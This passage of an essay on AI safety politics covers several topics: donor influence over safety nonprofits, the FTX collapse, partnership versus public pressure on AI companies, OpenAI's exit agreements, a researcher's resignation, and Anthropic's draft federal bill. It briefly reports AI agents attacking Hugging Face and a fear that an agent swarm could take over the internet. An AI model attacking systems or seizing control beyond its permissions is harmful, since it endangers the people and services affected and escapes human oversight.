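- Binding pledges. A founder who can withdraw a promise has power over everyone hoping to benefit, even without meaning to use it. Moving the shares irrevocably into a charity would help. A donor-advised fund, a charitable account from which the donor recommends grants, is a weaker solution. The donor can't take the money back, but can still decide which groups get it and can leave it in the account for years.

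- Caps. A nonprofit with a $5 million budget and a 20% cap could take at most $1 million from Anthropic employees. Losing that would hurt, but it wouldn't close the organisation. The cap has to cover all of a company's employees together, because one critical report could offend them all.

- Disclosure. Readers can judge a report better if they know who paid for its authors' salaries. Transformer follows this practice when it tells readers that Coefficient is its main funder, but a disclosed donor can still stop giving.

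The same reply proposes that other donors pay people to look for mistakes in AI work that might have pleased Anthropic's shareholders. This may be the most useful of these ideas, because it doesn't depend on recipients noticing their own bias. It would need donors with no stake in Anthropic, and the field has too few of them.

### Losing the money and being influenced by it

People who worry about Anthropic's donations often mention FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was one of effective altruism's leading donors and is now serving 25 years for fraud. FTX also bought roughly 8% of Anthropic in 2021, and its bankruptcy estate sold the stake in 2024 for $884 million, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*.

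The main lesson of FTX is that nonprofits can suddenly lose their funding. One forum member estimated that its Future Fund had awarded perhaps $150 million to $200 million across all causes. When FTX collapsed, grantees lost money they had been promised. BERI, a nonprofit that supports safety researchers, voluntarily returned some of the money it had already received, and the charity Effective Ventures repaid some in a settlement. People who had left their jobs to start safety projects had to compete for much less funding.

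Jeff Kaufman, who runs the pandemic detection work at SecureBio, points out that Anthropic employees earned their shares legitimately, so courts would have no reason to reclaim their donations even if the whole AI industry crashed. The shares could still lose most of their value before anyone donates them. A nonprofit can protect itself by hiring only with money it has already received and by selling donated shares immediately, which would also keep its savings from depending on the success of the company it studies.

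These precautions would do much less to limit donors' influence. Safety groups rarely had to judge cryptocurrency exchanges, so FTX's donations threatened their budgets more than their findings. They do have to judge Anthropic, so the greater threat from its employees' donations is to their findings. The more reliable these employees are as donors, the more a nonprofit stands to lose by offending them.

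Even after FTX collapsed, a forum member who had spoken to Bankman-Fried admitted to being wary of insulting him in case he became powerful again. Donors who still have billions to give away will probably make people even more reluctant to criticize them.

Savings help with both risks. A nonprofit with enough money saved to run for two years could keep operating after a crash in Anthropic's shares, or after publishing a report that every donor at Anthropic hated.

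## Public pressure as an alternative to partnership

Safety advocates can also put public pressure on a company through leaks, resignations, protests and campaigns for new laws. For years, much of the AI safety community avoided open conflict because it expected to lose more than it would gain. Since 2024 companies have given way to public pressure several times, but they have changed their rules and promises much more readily than how fast they build AI.

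### The argument for staying friendly

In 2022 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, explained why the AI safety movement did not treat AI companies the way environmentalists treat oil companies. He thought a shaming campaign would mostly hurt the companies that would respond to it, which at the time were DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If they slowed down, the lead would pass to companies just behind them that cared less about safety, such as Facebook. He asked whether readers would rather see OpenAI build superintelligence in 2040 or Facebook build it in 2044. He added that if American rules held back both, China might build it in 2048.

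Alexander expected other losses too. The companies might stop funding safety teams and giving them access to the latest models. AI researchers who were neutral about safety might start to see its advocates the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists. Companies that were willing to discuss a common policy on publishing dangerous results, or to help draft regulation, might lose interest.

He admitted that he had made up the dates and that a much longer delay could change the answer. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a careful company would have a 60% chance of building superintelligence safely in 2040, a careless one would have a 40% chance in the same year, and each further year of safety research adds 3 percentage points. If a campaign hands the lead to the careless company and delays superintelligence by four years, the chance of a safe outcome is 52%, lower than the 60% without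 the campaign. If the delay is seven years, the chance is 61%, slightly higher than without the campaign. The argument therefore depends on how long the delay would be and how much more careful the leading companies are.

### The reply from people who want confrontation

Critics of the friendly approach say that the careful companies helped start the race. Alexander agreed that people worried about safety had helped found all three companies, and that creating OpenAI had probably set off a race with DeepMind. Daniel Filan, a researcher at METR, said in an interview quoted in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* that if people deeply concerned about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, "you might think that something was going wrong".

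Many campaigners also want laws that bind every company, which would stop a careless competitor from taking the lead. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Alexander had also considered regulation, but thought China was the biggest problem with it. American senators still disagreed about this at a 2026 hearing, where one argued that China's government would never let AI get out of control and would stop when it met the same dangers, while another thought China cared too little about human life.

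Alexander's fear of alienating AI researchers looks less justified now than it did in 2022. More than 1,100 researchers at leading companies have signed a petition asking the US government to help slow AI development, NDTV Profit reports. Google DeepMind employees in London are trying to form a union, partly to influence how the company uses its technology. Signing the petition was fairly safe, since it asks the government to act and doesn't commit anyone to quit. Years of friendly contact may have helped persuade the signatories, so the petition doesn't prove that hostility would have worked then.

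The companies also look less careful than they did then. OpenAI has broken up several safety teams, and Anthropic has dropped its promise to pause. But Alexander was right that cooperation brings access. METR could not have examined four companies' internal models without it. Nobody has tested his main prediction, that pressure would put someone worse in the lead, because no campaign has yet held back a leading company for long.

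In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that the pause some people proposed in 2023 made little sense because the models then were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. He compares studying them to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. This is a reasonable point about alignment research, but governments could have used the extra time to write laws, and Anthropic grew enormously in the years it did not slow down.

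### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company or reveal the promise itself. Anyone who refused could lose their vested equity, which for some was most of their wealth. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, although he expected to lose equity worth about 85% of what his family owned.

Sam Altman replied the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He said he was embarrassed by the clause and had not known about it. Vox then published company documents, some with Altman's signature, that allowed OpenAI to take back vested equity. Within a week of the first article, OpenAI had removed the clause from its standard paperwork and released former staff from the promise, unless the company had made the same promise to them.

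The scandal also affected Anthropic, a competitor. In July 2024 one of its co-founders, Sam McCandlish, acknowledged on LessWrong that some of the company's severance agreements had included promises not to criticise it. He said Anthropic was removing those promises and would not enforce them against anyone who raised a safety concern.

OpenAI gave up little to end the scandal. It did not have to delay a model or spend more on safety, and former staff still had to keep its secrets. In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for more protection, because ordinary whistleblower laws cover illegal activity and many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal.

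### Jacob Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage when a model learns from huge amounts of data. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". He had chosen Anthropic partly for its reputation on safety, according to Indulgexpress's *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*.

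According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), Coxon thought the safety work was inadequate given the pressure to compete, though he did not call it fake. He also thought private companies should not be making this decision alone. The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence.

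Politicians paid attention. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had long struggled to get meetings with lawmakers, but Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him describing a meeting with one representative that at least six members of Congress ended up joining. In a poll that Mowshowitz also cites, AI's importance to voters rose as much in one week as it had in the whole previous year, though it still ranked only 22nd out of 39 issues. The resignation was not the only cause, because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face only two months earlier.

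Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published his essay calling for slower progress. He proposed three steps.

1. Every frontier company takes in embedded evaluators.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where competition law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

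Coxon probably had more effect on when Amodei published and how many people listened than on what Amodei believed. Amodei himself gave other reasons, saying that AI had begun to speed up AI research and that he feared a more capable swarm like the one at OpenAI could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He had also signed a statement in July on the possible need to buy time, according to insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»*. Altman said that OpenAI had been discussing the subject for weeks.

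Anthropic didn't stop training models. By "pacing", Amodei meant taking enough time to make models safe, and in November he still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". When Anthropic postponed its next model that month, it continued smaller-scale research, which will make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Coxon had wanted government intervention or a slowdown by all the companies together, but neither had happened by early December.

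### Anthropic's draft bill

Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* reports that in June 2026 Anthropic asked Congress not to block state AI laws unless it passed a "rigorous" federal one. Anthropic then privately gave a few congressional offices a draft federal bill, which Politico published on 16 October. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's summary, the bill would require developers to test models, publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents. Outside evaluators would regularly review each of the largest developers and have 72 hours to report an imminent danger.

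Critics objected mainly to the limits on who could stop a dangerous model. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied within days in a statement that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

| Subject | The leaked draft | Cimino's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping a model | Only the Commerce Department could act, by asking a federal court in Washington for an order that would expire after 45 days | Courts need a meaningful standard, but not one so high that nobody uses the power |
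| How dangerous it must be | A foreseeable, near-term risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people | It is probably time to reconsider the threshold, which came from California law |
| State laws | Federal law would override state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting | New wording would make clear that states keep a role in evaluator standards and in companies' ability to shut models down |
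| Evaluators | They would register with the government but need no licence | Anthropic would propose requirements and was considering how to stop companies shopping for a lenient evaluator |

Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, thought the draft would make it extremely hard to stop a reckless company. The government would have to prove that a catastrophe was imminent and that no milder measure would work, and the judge would not defer to its experts. Wiblin wasn't sure that a credible 10% chance of human extinction within a year would be enough. The draft also listed halting a dangerous model among the powers states would lose, but a drafting gap left that clause without effect. If Anthropic had closed the gap, California could not have stopped a company even if the state's whole government believed the company was about to cause a disaster.

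Anthropic had reasons besides profit to fear a powerful regulator. The Trump administration had banned it from Pentagon contracts and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*. Wiblin accepted that officials might abuse a broad power to punish the company. He suggested letting state attorneys general ask the same federal court for an order. This is a good answer because a judge would still protect Anthropic from a vengeful official, and public safety would no longer depend on one cabinet secretary.

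The draft had some merits. It would let a court stop a company from using a dangerous model internally, which earlier proposals had neglected. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI called it "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier companies had offered, though weaker in important ways than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill already before the House. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, thought it did wider damage. Anthropic had long argued that being a leading AI company would give it influence in Washington, which it could use to press for adequate laws, but it had used that influence to propose a law weaker than the one already before the House.

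Anthropic's position has since changed considerably. The outline for a federal law that Amodei published on 30 November would have government agencies or licensed organisations test models. It also opposes broad limits on state laws, as Mowshowitz notes. But Anthropic may have been adapting to a new Congress as much as answering its friendly critics. Democrats won both houses on 3 November, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that later that month one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors announced that the Act would let stronger state laws survive.

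Amodei's outline is also only an essay. Wiblin complained in the autumn that Anthropic had not offered to let states themselves halt training. A general promise to respect stricter state laws doesn't settle who can stop a model in an emergency.

### Staff, customers and political favour

Wiblin thinks pressure works partly because companies fear their staff will decide they work for the bad guys, which would make it harder to keep and hire talented people. The exit agreements fit this explanation best. Every OpenAI employee would leave one day, so the clause threatened all of them, and the company could not easily defend it to people it needed. Amodei's story about recruits telling other companies why they chose Anthropic also suggests that frontier companies care about their reputation with job candidates.

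Political favour seems to have mattered more in the dispute over the draft bill. Other companies may have noticed the change in politics too. Meta withdrew $25 million, about 40% of its planned spending on AI politics in the midterms, according to a journalist whom Mowshowitz quotes. It did not explain why. There is little sign that customers influenced any of the three episodes.

Sympathetic insiders were important in two of these cases. Vox needed former employees willing to talk and someone to supply documents, and Coxon's warning drew attention because he had helped build the models. By comparison, a protest outside Anthropic's office in March 2026 attracted between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. Outsiders could find the draft bill's faults themselves by reading the leaked text, but Wiblin still urged Anthropic's employees to object internally because he expected the policy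 team to listen to them.

Some of these companies' most effective critics once took jobs there, which makes partnership and pressure harder to separate than people assumed in the 2022 debate. But they can help a campaign only if they can speak out, and OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October has made some of their former colleagues afraid to do so.

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, has recorded interviews with current and former employees of AI companies about whether AI could cause human extinction. Most such testimony comes from former employees. Mowshowitz says that company culture discourages current staff from taking part and that some, especially at Anthropic, lack permission. He takes this as evidence that companies don't promote fears of extinction as a marketing trick, since they would then want their employees to talk. This is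 fair evidence against the crudest version of the accusation, but a company may want its executives to control the message. The interviews can't show how common these fears are, because the people who worry most have the most reason to volunteer.

### What pressure costs

Evaluators have the most to lose from applying public pressure, because a company can refuse them access to its next model. So far, moderate criticism has not led to such a refusal. METR's president and Apollo's chief executive both testified at a Senate hearing on rogue AI in 2026, and both organisations signed agreements with OpenAI that November. But testifying is much milder than calling for a boycott, which neither organisation has done.

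Criticism also falls unevenly, as Alexander predicted. Anthropic's draft bill infuriated the company's allies, and Nathan Calvin, an advocate of stricter AI laws, said parts of it left him "viscerally angry". Companies that had proposed no bill avoided the argument. If they conclude that they should propose nothing, critics will have less to improve. Critics can reduce this problem by naming the better parts of a proposal, as Bullock did, and by publicly asking the other companies whether they would support a stronger law.

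Violence is a more serious danger. On 10 April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters and reportedly found a list of other AI executives' addresses in his bag. He had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence.

The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, parted with its new director of public engagement, John Sherman, a little over two weeks after hiring him, when clips surfaced of him saying that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman said that he regretted the words and had meant that the public would want to shut the labs down. Transformer argues that organised politics gives angry people something better to do, and points out that decades of climate activism have not led to the violence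 against oil executives that one might expect. That record is reassuring about movements in general, but it doesn't rule out a killing by a single attacker.

The commentator Anton Leicht worries that a mass movement would drop the risk of extinction in favour of more popular causes, such as stopping data centres. He also thinks it could damage the credibility of the movement's experts, which he considers its best asset. In a 2025 poll, extinction came last among the public's concerns about AI. But supporters of a mass movement conclude from the same result that the issue needs a coalition to get on the agenda at all.

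### How radical groups affect moderate ones

The radical flank effect is the influence of a movement's radicals on its moderates. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested it in two online experiments with 2,772 people. Participants read about a moderate group and a more radical one in the animal rights or climate movement. When the radical group used radical tactics, such as destroying property, participants thought the moderate group was less radical and supported it more. A radical group with extreme aims but ordinary tactics did not have this effect.

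Some evidence also comes from a real campaign. For *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (2024), Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues surveyed about 1,400 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25 motorway around London. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a more conventional environmental group.

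Violence looks much less useful over a whole campaign. In *Do Contemporaneous Armed Challenges Affect the Outcomes of Mass Nonviolent Campaigns?*, Chenoweth and Schock (2015) examined movements between 1900 and 2006 that sought to overthrow governments or win independence. Armed groups operating at the same time had no consistent direct effect on the peaceful campaigns, but they tended to reduce participation, which made success less likely.

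None of this research measured what a company does. A frontier company might find METR's inspections more acceptable if the alternative were Casar's ban, but it might also stop trusting anyone who seems connected to the people demanding a ban. The effect also depends on the public being able to tell moderates from radicals, which is harder in AI safety because the two often share donors, online forums and friends. An evaluator that needs access to models can leave campaigning to groups that don't need it, but the evaluator will benefit from their pressure only if people can see that it is separate from them.
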